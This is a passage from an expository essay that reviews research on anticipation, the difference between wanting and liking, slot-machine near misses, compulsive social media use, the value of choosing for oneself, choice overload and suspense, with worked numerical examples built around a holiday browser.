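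Asking people to think about a purchase probably makes it more prominent in their minds than usual. In the second study, 2,266 adults received phone notifications at random times and reported how happy they felt, from 0 to 100, and whether they were thinking about something they intended to buy. They were thinking about a purchase 19% of the time. People thinking about a future experience were 2.4 points happier than people who weren't thinking about a purchase. Thinking about a future possession made no detectable difference.

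Cheerful people might think about concerts more often, so Kumar and colleagues also compared each person with themselves at other moments. In this comparison, the gain from thinking about an experience fell to 1.2 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. It still cannot rule out that people think about concerts when they are already in a good mood.

Behaviour in queues showed a similar contrast. The researchers collected 149 newspaper reports of people waiting in line and had coders who did not know the hypothesis rate each crowd's mood. Crowds that sang or played games were mostly waiting for experiences, while crowds that rioted or smashed windows tended to be waiting for goods. Newspapers may prefer to report certain kinds of queue, but 97 students who recalled a long queue they had stood in also rated waiting for an experience as more pleasant than waiting for goods.

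These studies show that anticipation adds some pleasure, mostly when people look forward to experiences. They measure feelings and behaviour only during the wait, so they leave open how anticipation compares with the outcome. The average gain of one or two points out of 100 is small for someone who spends an hour browsing every evening, but some people may enjoy daydreaming far more than others.

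### A model with three phases

Baucells and Bellezza's anticipation-event-recall model puts the waiting, the event and the memory of it into one total. A person's utility at any moment t is

u(t) = v(c(t) − r(t)) × f(t)

Here c is how good the event is, whether the person is imagining it, living through it or remembering it. The reference point r is what they have become used to. The function v turns the difference between c and r into a feeling and gives losses extra weight, and f shrinks that feeling according to how distant the event is. During the event, f is 1. The total value is the sum of u over all three phases.

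The main difference from Loewenstein's model is the reference point, r, which is zero when the person first hears about the event and rises towards c at a speed α as they imagine it. Their excitement wears off, and the event is less of a thrill when it arrives, whereas in Loewenstein's model looking forward to a holiday doesn't make the holiday itself less enjoyable.

A simplified version shows what this does to the total. Suppose the event is worth 1 a day before the person gets used to it, and its value shrinks by a constant rate ρ for each day of distance before or after. For a wait of W days and an event of L days, the totals are

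Anticipation = [exp(−αW) − exp(−ρW)] / (ρ − α)

Event = exp(−αW) × [1 − exp(−αL)] / α

Recall = exp(−α(W + L)) / ρ

The table uses a week's holiday with invented values of 0.02 for α and 0.1 for ρ.

| Days of waiting | Anticipation | Event | Recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 15.2 |
| 14 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 17.9 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 14.6 |
| 60 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 8.3 |

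The best wait is about ten days, which gives a total value of 18.1. After a month of waiting, anticipation is worth far more than the holiday, but the person would have been better off with a complete surprise. Anticipation can therefore make up a large share of the total because waiting has greatly reduced the pleasure of the event itself.

In the full model, larger events fade more slowly with distance. Baucells and Bellezza conclude that most of the value of a small treat such as an ice cream comes from eating it, while anticipation matters most for medium-sized events such as a weekend away, and memory for something like a honeymoon. Repeated postponement is also less tempting in the model, because each further delay adds less if the person has already been looking forward for a long time. Someone who browses for the same cottage all year might tire of it in this way, though a new destination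 could renew the excitement.

The evidence for the model is much thinner than the theory. The model predicts that excitement is high when people first hear about an event, dips in the middle of the wait, and rises again near the date. Jevons and Loewenstein described only the rise. When 282 people imagined having a ticket for a concert three months away, 61% said the graph with the dip best matched how they would feel, and 27% chose a steady rise.

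Baucells and Bellezza then asked 373 people who had signed up for a Tough Mudder obstacle race how excited they were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among those in the first third of their wait, 88% answered 6 or 7, compared with 70% in the middle third and 81% in the last. The survey measured feelings about a real event, but each person answered only once, so the dip comes from comparing different people. Excitement about a gruelling race may also include a lot of nervousness.

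Another study asked 155 people how far ahead they would like to hear about various pleasant events if nothing needed arranging. Their answers averaged about 60 days for a two-week holiday, 18 days for a weekend away, a week for dinner at a fancy restaurant and a day for an ice cream. These hypothetical choices suggest that people want some time to look forward, and more of it for bigger events, but they don't show that looking forward to a holiday is worth more than the holiday. Baucells and Bellezza didn't measure anticipation, the event itself and recall together for any event.

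### Whether looking forward spoils the event

If anticipation reduces later enjoyment, as the model assumes, a system that encourages anticipation may do some harm. Elaine Chan and Anirban Mukhopadhyay studied people waiting for plays, concerts and chocolate, in experiments described in HKUST's *When choosing makes good things better* (2010). Baucells and Bellezza report that participants who waited a week for the chocolate rated it more highly than those who got it at once and those who waited two or four weeks. Ratings fell after participants ate the chocolate, however long they had waited.

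Vichiengior, Ackermann and Palmer (2024), in *When waiting makes sense*, looked at how intensely people anticipate something rather than how long they wait. Across five studies, 616 students in France and Thailand waited about an hour for a chocolate tasting, a jam tasting or a salsa class. They rated the product or activity on a seven-point scale before the wait, after the wait and after trying it, and in three of the studies again two weeks later. They also reported how much they had thought about it, felt excited about it and prepared for it.

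Students who anticipated the chocolate, jam or dancing more keenly generally grew fonder of it during the hour's wait, though the salsa study didn't show this clearly. Vichiengior and colleagues conclude that the benefit lasted after the students had tried it. In all five studies, each extra point of anticipation went with an additional rise of 0.09 to 0.25 points in ratings from before the wait to just after the experience.

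This result is weaker than it looks. The total rise is the change during the wait plus the change on trying the thing, and the analysis holds the second part constant, leaving only the change during the wait. If high hopes made the tasting disappointing, the analysis would exclude that disappointment. The ratings two weeks later are a better test of whether the benefit lasts. Their link with anticipation was not significant in two of the three studies and was marginal in the third.

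The experimental comparisons are more useful. In three of the studies, the researchers gave randomly chosen students information about what was coming, which made them anticipate it more keenly. Trying it then raised their ratings about as much as it raised the other students'. In the jam study, for example, the average rise was 0.48 with information and 0.46 without. An hour of encouraged anticipation therefore didn't noticeably improve or spoil the experience. However, the ratings measure what students thought of the jam, not how much they enjoyed eating it, and months of imagining a holiday could have a different effect.

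### Buying a lottery ticket for the hope

Lottery tickets are the most likely case where people get mostly anticipation, because almost no buyer wins the prize they are waiting for. Suppose a ticket costs €3 and has a one in ten million chance of winning €15 million, so that it returns €1.50 on average. A buyer who knows this might still pay for a few days of imagining a house by the sea, and the ticket would be a fair deal if those daydreams were worth at least the remaining €1.50 to them.

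Another buyer might believe the chance is one in a million. To them, the ticket looks like a bargain worth €15, and they would buy it even if they got no pleasure from waiting. They may enjoy the same daydreams as the first buyer, but they are mistaken about the outcome, which could lead them to spend far too much.

Economic theories differ on whether pleasant daydreams require mistaken beliefs. In Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker's model, people choose to be optimistic because it feels good, and accept that this leads to some bad decisions. Baucells and Bellezza argue that people can picture a wonderful outcome while judging its probability accurately. Their model covers only events that are certain, but they suggest that extending it to uncertain events would explain why people respond more to the possibility of an outcome than to its probability.

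In Caplin and Leahy's terms, the pleasure of hoping, h(p), could jump as soon as the chance of winning, p, rises above zero and then hardly increase. A buyer who feels this way needs only one ticket, since a second doubles the chance of winning but adds little pleasure. They would also want to buy it well before the draw. Someone who overestimates the odds has reason to buy many tickets but no particular reason to buy them early. Slot machines settle each bet within seconds, so savouring a distant prize can explain little of their appeal.

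A single ticket sale doesn't show whether the buyer was paying for the hope of winning or had misjudged the odds, and it doesn't show that the buyer enjoys the wait. A person who plays the same numbers every week may keep buying mainly because they dread seeing those numbers win in a week they didn't play. Telling buyers the true odds would be more informative, because those who had misjudged their chances should then buy less, while those who were paying for the hope should buy about as much as before.

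People who browse holidays knowing that they will book at most one trip this year can still enjoy imagining the others. If someone instead believes that each search will soon end in a trip, correcting that belief might save them some disappointment, but it might also take away the pleasure of looking.

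## Wanting something without enjoying it

Looking forward to a holiday feels good at the time, even if the trip later disappoints. But an urge to look at holidays can lead a person to do so without giving any pleasure before or after.

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review the main theory of how people can want something without enjoying it, which they first proposed in 1993. They distinguish wanting, the motivational pull of a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. They argue that the two depend on different brain systems, and that drug addiction develops when wanting grows but liking does not.

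### Rats that liked sugar but would not eat

In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces. Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. These expressions show how much an animal likes a taste, separately from how hard it will work to get it.

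Drugs that block dopamine did not reduce the rats' lip-licking. Other rats lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions central to reward. They never ate or drank voluntarily, but they licked their lips as usual when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and then gaped at it, so the lip-licking was not just a fixed reflex.

Raising dopamine increased wanting, again without changing liking. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, describes similar experiments in which extra dopamine made rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it.

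Wanting and liking are also separate in people. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, enjoy chocolate milkshakes as much as other people do. When they take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, up to 45% may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Some patients also crave far more of their medication than their doctors prescribed, without necessarily liking it more than other patients do.

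The division between wanting and liking is better established than the idea that each has its own brain chemical. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, 116 volunteers took a placebo, a dopamine blocker or naltrexone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors, and then rated how much they wanted and liked everyday items such as candles and batteries. Naltrexone lowered the wanting ratings, although researchers usually link opioids to liking. Robinson and Berridge accept that dopamine is only one part of the process behind wanting.

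The most extreme experiment made rats want something painful. Researchers stimulated each rat's amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and motivation, when the rat came near a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks. These rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks remained unpleasant. The experiment shows that an animal can want something it does not like at all, but the effect required direct brain stimulation. Robinson and Berridge think that wanting without any liking may occur in only a few extreme cases of human addiction.

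### How a cue acquires its pull

Robinson and Berridge call this kind of wanting incentive salience. The brain attaches it to rewards and their cues, so that a cue catches attention and attracts the animal or person. Some rats approach a signal for food rather than the place where the food will arrive. Drug users sometimes search the floor for pebbles that look like pieces of the drug. The enthusiastic pecking that Iigaya and colleagues interpreted as savouring could also be this kind of wanting, because pecking does not show whether a pigeon is enjoying the wait.

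A cue can become more attractive when the reward is uncertain. Rats approach a cue more keenly if food follows it half the time than if food always follows it. This might help explain the appeal of gambling and of checking for replies.

Incentive salience differs from wanting in the everyday sense. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that an everyday desire has a goal the person could state, whereas incentive salience depends on the cue, what the person has learned about it, and the state of their brain. A smoker can wish to quit while cues still trigger an urge to smoke.

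People may not notice that they want something. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too weak to feel, and they said that both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Their choices suggested that they were motivated to get the drug, even though they reported no pleasure from it.

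In this theory, addiction begins when repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system more responsive to drug cues. This change, called sensitization, can last for years after a person stops taking the drug. It produces surges of wanting when a cue appears rather than a constant craving, and it depends heavily on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically don't crave a cigarette until a long flight is nearly over and they can expect to smoke soon.

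Wanting can grow without liking disappearing. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high. Robinson and Berridge therefore claim only that wanting grows out of proportion to liking.

Suppose that on a free evening the holiday browser would get enjoyment of 0.5 from a rental site and 1 from a novel. An email about a price drop adds 1.5 to the site's decision utility, raising it to 2. The person then opens the site 73% of the time, as in the earlier example, although they would enjoy the novel twice as much. A reward model fitted to these choices would include the email's effect in its estimate of what the person values.

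Other theories explain compulsive drug use without raised incentive salience. In one, people take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal or other distress. In another, drug use becomes an automatic habit. Robinson and Berridge reply that people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and that someone who keeps finding new ways to pay for drugs is not following a fixed routine. These replies are good for severe addiction but weaker for opening an app, which takes no ingenuity and which a person might do out of habit or to escape a bad mood.

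### People who want a prize more and like it less

Experiments with ordinary rewards suggest that wanting and liking can also separate in people without addictions. In *Lusting while loathing*, Litt, Khan and Shiv (2010) studied people who had just failed to get something they hoped for. According to Rigoglioso (2009), writing for Stanford's business school, participants solved puzzles after hearing that the top quarter would receive a gift. The researchers then told participants at random that they had succeeded or failed.

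Those who failed said they would pay more for the gift than those who succeeded. Everyone then did a second set of tasks and won the gift. When the researchers offered to swap it for another item of equal value, people who had failed the first time were more likely to accept. Litt, Khan and Shiv conclude that the setback made people want the gift more and like it less. In a second experiment, people who missed out on an expected reward more often chose a similar item, but judged it less favourably.

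The first part of this result may have a simpler explanation, because someone who has already won a gift has less reason to buy another. The exchange is a fairer comparison, because everyone had the gift by then. But liking is inferred from the choice to trade, and people may have traded for reasons other than how much they liked the gift. The pattern also appeared mainly in people who feel emotions less intensely.

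People can also like something more without being more motivated to pursue it. In *Wanting, liking, and preference construction*, Dai, Brendl and Ariely (2010) found that men rated attractive male faces as more pleasant than other male faces but were no more motivated to keep looking at them. A site that judged photographs only by viewing time would miss this difference in how pleasant the men found the faces.

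### Near misses on slot machines

A near miss is a losing spin that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. On an ordinary slot machine, it gives no information about the next spin. If players dislike near misses but want to keep playing after them, near misses would be a clear case of wanting without liking.

Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, using 40 volunteers and a simplified slot machine. On each trial, the player or the computer chose one of six symbols, and then a reel spun. The player won 50p if the chosen symbol stopped on the winning line, which happened on a sixth of trials. On a third of trials, it stopped one position away. After each spin, players rated how pleased they were with the result and how much they wanted to continue.

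When players had chosen the symbol themselves, near misses pleased them less than other losses but made them more eager to keep playing. Most of the increase in motivation came from spins in which the symbol passed through the winning line and stopped just beyond it. Near misses did not have this motivating effect when the computer had chosen the symbol. In a separate group of 15 people, brain scans showed that near misses activated some of the same regions as wins.

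The players may have wanted to continue because they thought they were improving. A near miss in target practice is a sign of progress, and people may apply the same reasoning to a game of chance. This would explain why it mattered who chose the symbol, even though the odds were the same. If so, near misses motivate players by making them wrongly expect to do better, and their wish to continue need not be separate from what they expect to enjoy.

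*Autonomic responses during Gambling* reports that several other studies also found near misses unpleasant but motivating. In *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*, Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024) ran four larger, preregistered replications with 148 to 172 people each. Near misses again made players want to continue, and also led them to spin sooner and bet more. But players found them more pleasant than other losses, and a second experiment confirmed this. Near misses seem to motivate players, but they are not dependable evidence that wanting rises as liking falls.

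It is also unclear whether near misses keep people playing for longer. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2020) reviews the evidence and finds serious problems with the best-known positive studies. In one, the researchers placed a near miss before every win, so a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin. In Pisklak and colleagues' own experiment, 178 students continued to a stage where the game secretly stopped paying out. Those who saw near misses at this stage did not play significantly more than those whose losses were more obvious. Experiments with pigeons found no clear effect either, though a further one suggested that this kind of test might miss a real effect.

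Stange and Dixon (2020) found a similar gap between urges and behaviour with scratch cards, in a preregistered replication of *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*. Near misses strengthened people's urge to continue, but they did not buy more cards.

### Does social media work the same way?

Critics often compare social media feeds to slot machines. Likes and replies do arrive unpredictably, but *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* points out that there is no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms use a slot machine's pattern of rewards. The comparison also doesn't show whether users enjoy what they get.

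Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, asked people about wanting and liking separately. They combined three online surveys, mostly of students, and 240 people answered both sets of questions. The table shows how strongly wanting and liking each correlated with three measures of use.

| Measure of use | Wanting | Liking |
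|---|---|---|
| How often people checked | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Problematic use | 0.63 | −0.04 |
| Time spent per day | 0.35 | 0.14 |

People who reported stronger urges checked social media more often and had more problems, such as giving up other activities. People who enjoyed social media more did not check it more often or have more problems. This fits the theory, but the survey relied on self-reports collected at one time. Someone who checks constantly may infer that they must have strong urges.

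A larger, preregistered survey of 411 young adults, *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* (Wadsley and Ihssen, 2022), used similar questions and found a less striking difference between wanting and liking. This time, liking was associated with all three measures of use, explaining 5% to 6% of the differences between people in each. Adding wanting explained another 13% for checking and 12% for problematic use, but only 2% for time spent, which liking predicted slightly better than wanting did. Frequent checking may therefore be a better sign of an urge than a long session.

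The same participants pressed keys to move towards or away from app logos on a screen. They took 0.67 seconds to approach social media logos and 0.78 seconds to approach logos of other apps, such as maps and weather. People who approached the social media logos especially quickly tended to check social media more often, but the link was weak, and they had no more problems than others. A fast response to a logo seems to be normal among young users and does not identify those who struggle.

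What people do on a platform may also matter. In a survey of 676 Facebook users, *Disentangling the role of users' preferences and impulsivity traits* (2018) found that problematic use was associated with posting status updates, playing games and using notifications. Notifications could be cues that trigger wanting, or people who already check often may just be more likely to use them. The paper calls the label "Facebook addiction" misleading because it hides these differences in use.

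### How hard people work for TikTok

Asking people about their urges may not separate wanting from liking very well. In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues instead measured how readily people would work for time on an app. They repeatedly offered participants two to five points for clicking a mouse at a set speed for 8 to 17 seconds. Participants believed that more points would earn them more time on the app. If they refused, they waited as long as the clicking would have taken and got one point.

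The researchers modelled the chance of accepting an offer, in simplified form, as

P(accept) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(α + R − E))]

R is the value of the reward to the person, and E is how much the effort deters them. The extra term, α, is the person's general readiness to accept any offer, which the researchers used to measure wanting. With invented values of 1.5 for R and 2 for E, a person accepts 38% of the time if α is 0 and 62% of the time if α is 1.

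In the first experiment, 95 young adults worked for access to TikTok in one session and Netflix in another, then rated their enjoyment while using each. They enjoyed TikTok less. Their wanting did not differ between the two, although the evidence for no difference was weak. The gap between wanting and liking was therefore larger for TikTok, but only because liking was lower. Robinson and Berridge's theory predicts that the gap comes from stronger wanting.

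The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not. The first group showed no clear sign of wanting TikTok more than the second group, but they enjoyed it more. In both experiments, wanting was also unrelated to scores on a widely used questionnaire about social media addiction. These results are evidence against the idea that people who feel addicted to TikTok generally want it strongly and enjoy it little.

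The experiments are weaker evidence against brief urges. Participants in the second experiment also worked for a version of TikTok without colour or sound. They found it about one standard deviation less pleasant, yet α did not change. α may have measured a pull that does not depend on pleasure, such as incentive salience, but it could equally have measured a willingness to click rather than sit and wait, whatever the reward. The task also offered points instead of the notifications that might prompt someone to pick up a phone at home, and Gunschera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test responses to cues.

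### When heavy use is a compulsion

Robinson and Berridge call an addicted person's urge "compulsive" when it is so strong that the person may resist it many times but will probably give in eventually. For example, someone who faces 20 such urges a day and resists each one 95% of the time would give in at least once on 64% of days, if the urges were independent. They don't use the word to mean that the person has no choice, because people who are addicted can often resist and do respond to threats and incentives.

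Heavy use alone doesn't show that a person has urges of this kind. Someone may spend three hours a day on an app because they enjoy it, while someone who checks it for ten seconds at a time may wish they could stop. People's descriptions of themselves aren't reliable evidence either. In Wadsley and Ihssen's survey, 30% of participants believed they were addicted to social media, but only 6% met the proposed threshold for a disorder. That threshold is disputed, and some participants below it may still have had difficulty controlling their use. Gunschera and colleagues suggest that addiction questionnaires may measure distress or a feeling of lost control, which deserve help even if the cause differs from that of drug addiction.

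Better evidence would show that a person's urges are stronger than their enjoyment and that they try to cut down but fail. Experiments on self-control and on deactivating accounts can help test this. If the holiday browser enjoys looking at cottages for an hour every evening, it would be a mistake to call this a compulsion. The word fits better if they keep deciding to stop, return whenever a price alert arrives, and seldom enjoy the browsing.

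## Choosing, browsing and finding out as ends in themselves

Some people browse holiday houses every evening with no troubling urge to do so and no trip in mind. They like comparing the houses, so their browsing may reveal nothing about where they want to go. Procedural utility is the value a person gets from how something comes about, apart from the result. It can come from having a choice, searching through the options, or finding out how something turns out. A diner may like having a long menu but hate reading it, and a tennis fan who can't affect a match still wants to see who wins.

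### Sen's garden party

Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, describes a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted if the host insisted they take it, but they don't want to grab the best seat, so they pick a less comfortable one. An observer who recorded only which chair the guest took would conclude that the guest prefers the less comfortable chair.

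Sen handles this by including the process in what the person ranks. The "culmination outcome" is the chair the guest ends up in, and the "comprehensive outcome" also includes how they came to sit in it. Suppose the guest values the comfortable chair at 10 and the other at 6, but embarrassment lowers the value of the comfortable chair by 5 if they take it themselves. The guest then prefers the comfortable chair, 10 to 6, when the host assigns the seats, but prefers the other chair, 6 to 5, when choosing for themselves. Their taste in chairs hasn't changed, but a reward model that scores only chairs would have to give the same chair two different values.

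In this example, choosing makes the option worse, but it can also make an option better. Someone may be fonder of a cottage because they found it themselves.

Sen adds that people often have to choose before they have finished weighing the options. Suppose the holiday browser can't decide between a cottage near the sea and a larger one inland, and books the first because both will soon be gone. The booking shows that they didn't think the seaside cottage was worse, but not that they thought it was better or equally good. If they had thought the two were exactly equal, a £5 discount on the inland cottage would have been enough to make them choose it, and it probably wouldn't have been.

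A danger of Sen's approach is that an economist can explain any choice by supposing that the person liked or disliked the way it came about. The approach is useful only with separate evidence that people care about the process. Experimenters have looked for this evidence by keeping the outcomes the same and changing who chooses.

### What people give up to choose for themselves

Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, showed participants cues that indicated whether they would soon get to choose. Participants liked the cues for a choice more than those for no choice, although the money at stake was the same. Brain regions involved in reward also became more active while participants waited to choose.

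In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023) tested how much reward people would give up to choose for themselves. On each trial, participants decided whether to pick one of two abstract images or accept an image the computer had picked. Each image paid out with a fixed probability, which participants had learned in training. When the better of their own two images paid as often as the computer's, the 58 participants opted to pick for themselves 64% of the time. They did so even when one of their images always paid and the other never did, so that they had no real decision to make and a small chance of picking the wrong image by mistake.

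With another 36 people, the researchers made the computer's image pay more often, while the better of the participants' own images still paid 75% of the time.

| Chance that the computer's image pays | Trials on which people chose for themselves |
|---|---|
| 75% | 68% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 95% | 39% |

Munuera and colleagues estimate that people would be indifferent at a winning probability of 88%. Being able to choose was therefore worth about 13 percentage points, or 17% of the expected reward.

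Control seems to matter to this preference. When the researchers weakened the link between what participants picked and what they got, those who had just been made to accept the computer's pick were less keen to choose next time. Curiosity about the images doesn't explain the preference well, because the preference didn't fade as participants gained experience. Participants also didn't have an inflated view of their own images, since they estimated the odds of both kinds about equally well.

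People might still pay to choose because they think their own picks are luckier. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments in which choosing among equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people expect better results. Psychologists had long believed that choosing makes people expect better results, an effect they call an illusion of control.

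Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the value of control from the value of its results in another way. One participant could make a decision that affected two people's pay or hand it over to the other person, and stated the least effort the other person would have to put in for them to hand it over. At that level of effort, keeping control and giving it up were equally attractive. The researchers later offered the participant the same two sets of possible payments as lotteries, with no decision attached, and measured how much guaranteed money each lottery was worth to them. Suppose the lottery from giving up control was worth 120 and the one from keeping it was worth 100. Control itself must then have been worth 20. A large majority of participants valued control for its own sake.

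Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, measured how much people value control in pounds. In each round, 50 participants tried to pick the one of two coloured shapes that would win £10. The winner was random, so their own picks were worth £5 on average. They could instead let a computer algorithm pick, after seeing its success rate and its fee. For example, an algorithm that was right 90% of the time and charged £1 was worth about £8. The average participant was indifferent between picking and delegating only when the algorithm was worth £8.15, which is £3.15 more than their own picks.

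Overconfidence accounts for some of that £3.15, because participants thought they picked correctly 57% of the time. After allowing for this, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues put the premium at £2.50. In rounds where a wrong pick lost £10, it was £3.53. Participants also estimated quite accurately how often they had been right about whether to delegate, so they seem to have known that keeping control was costing them money.

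However, participants gave up little real money. The researchers paid each person the average result of ten rounds drawn from 120, so £3.15 in a single round was worth less than 3p in expected pay. Keeping control cost the average participant about 70p over the whole session, which someone might pay just to avoid watching a computer make 120 choices. Participants also had to take the algorithms' success rates on trust, because they saw no results in this part of the study.

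Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar finding, in which people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question. Participants gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves. Many people will probably pay a modest premium for control when little is at stake, but the same percentage may not apply to a larger decision such as a mortgage.

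These prices measure decision utility, so they show that people want to choose, not that they enjoy it. The ratings in Leotti and Delgado's study are better evidence of enjoyment, but participants were rating a cue on a screen. Choosing may also change how good the result feels. *Choice enhances touch pleasantness* concerns people who could choose where or how an experimenter touched them, and it cites older research in which people liked an option more after choosing it. If choosing improves the outcome, a site can't simply add a fixed bonus for choice to each house's value.

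### When choosing is a burden

Psychologists have worried for 25 years that too many options put people off, even though more options should please people who like to choose. The best-known evidence comes from a tasting table in a Californian supermarket. According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, 60% of passing shoppers stopped when the table held 24 jams and 40% stopped when it held six. Of those who stopped, 3% bought jam from the large display and 30% from the small one. Those who bought from the small display were also happier with their choice.

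Later experiments often failed to find this effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. Results varied widely between experiments, so extra options may still hurt in some settings and help in others.

Alexander Chernev and colleagues looked for those settings in *Choice overload*, a meta-analysis of 99 results. Extra options are more likely to overload people when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult (because of time pressure, for instance), and when people don't know what they want. People who only want to look around are less likely to feel overloaded than people who have to buy.

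Many of the tests may also have been too weak. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) considers shoppers who each have some chance of liking any given jam. If that chance is 10%, and shoppers buy whenever they like at least one jam, 47% should buy from a table of six and 92% from a table of 24. Equal sales at both tables would look like evidence against overload, even though something had put off nearly half the shoppers at the large table. The same argument makes the supermarket result more striking, since sales there fell sharply.

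The largest recent experiment, reported in *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems*, suggests that the limit can be very low. It involved 1.6 million shoppers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, these shoppers had asked a seller about a product but hadn't bought it, and then received a message showing that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones. Showing two products led to more purchases than showing one, three or four. About two-thirds of the drop from two products to three or four came from people who never started looking. The researchers suspect that shoppers feared picking the wrong product.

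The fall was smaller at weekends, and UCLA Anderson Review suggests that people with more free time may enjoy searching more. This is a guess, because Alibaba measured purchases rather than how people felt.

Other recent experiments find that people have too little choice. Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, gave 2,248 people £2.50 at a time to keep or donate. Offering more charities raised donations by about 4p and made donors more satisfied, but also tended to increase regret. Letting people split their money among several charities raised donations much more, by 23p, and had no clear effect on satisfaction or regret. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people offered four or 16 mental health exercises were more satisfied with their decision than people offered only one, and seemed more likely to do an exercise.

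Having a few options is usually better than having one, but whether adding more helps depends on the person and the task. Most of this research counts a purchase as success. The display of 24 jams attracted more people than the smaller one, and some of them may have enjoyed the tasting but bought nothing. Measuring success by purchases counts those visits as failures.

### Browsing without buying

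Marketing researchers have studied browsing for its own sake since the 1980s. Peter Bloch and Marsha Richins defined browsing as looking at a shop's goods for recreation or information with no current intention to buy. Online, people can also fill a basket without buying anything. In *The Determinants of Consumers' Online Shopping Cart Abandonment*, Monika Kukar-Kinney and Angeline Close (2010) surveyed shoppers about why they left things unbought. Many used the basket for entertainment or to organise their research, and some of those bought later or elsewhere.

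An abandoned basket can therefore mean several things. One person has enjoyed half an hour of choosing things they never meant to buy, another is waiting for a sale, and a third was put off by the delivery charge. A reminder email might be useful to the person waiting for a sale, but the first person has already had the enjoyment they wanted.

Dating apps make it especially easy to browse for the sake of browsing. *Mate Choice Plurality, Choice Overload, and Singlehood* reports that Tinder shows a daily user about 140 possible partners a day, and that people with access to more profiles search more. Elisabeth Timmermans and Elien De Caluwé (2017) developed a questionnaire on why people use Tinder, and its 13 motives include passing the time, distraction and curiosity as well as finding a relationship. Someone who swipes through profiles may therefore want entertainment rather than a date.

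Searching more doesn't prove that people enjoy it more, and asking them why they swipe may not reveal whether they do. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people sometimes pursue a goal inefficiently because the pursuit is pleasant, and that they have a motive not to notice this. A person might sincerely say they are looking for a partner but reject every promising match, because a match would end the search. If they admitted that they were searching only for enjoyment, the search might become less exciting.

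Suppose the holiday browser gets pleasure worth 3 from an evening of searching and finds a cottage worth 10. A better search tool finds a cottage worth 11 in two minutes, and the searching is then worth 0. The holiday is better, but the total value falls from 13 to 11. For someone who finds the evening of searching tedious, at −3, the new tool raises the total from 7 to 11. Both people book a better cottage, so a site that measures only bookings would record the same improvement for each.

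### Suspense and surprise

Part of the pleasure of searching may come from not knowing what is on the next page. The advance-information experiments described earlier found that people often want uncertain news at once, but with stories and sport they usually want it bit by bit. Viewers who have recorded a match will leave the room to avoid hearing the score.

Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, model a person who enjoys having their beliefs change, whatever the answer turns out to be. They might be a neutral spectator at a tennis match. Let μ be the chance the spectator currently gives one of the players. In a simple version of the model,

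Suspense = √E[(μ_next − μ_now)²]

Surprise = |μ_now − μ_before|

E stands for the average over what might happen next. Suspense is high when the spectator expects the odds to move a lot in the next few minutes, and surprise is high when the odds have just moved a lot. The value of the match is either the total suspense or the total surprise over its length.

Suppose the match starts at even odds and has two stages. The table compares three ways it could unfold.

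| How the odds move | Total suspense | Average total surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to a certain result at once | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% to 75% for either player, then the result | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 50% to 85% for either player, then the result | 0.71 | 0.60 |

For example, moving from 50% to 75% gives the spectator suspense of 0.25. The leader's chance of winning will then rise by 0.25 three times out of four and fall by 0.75 otherwise, which gives suspense of 0.43 and a total of 0.68.

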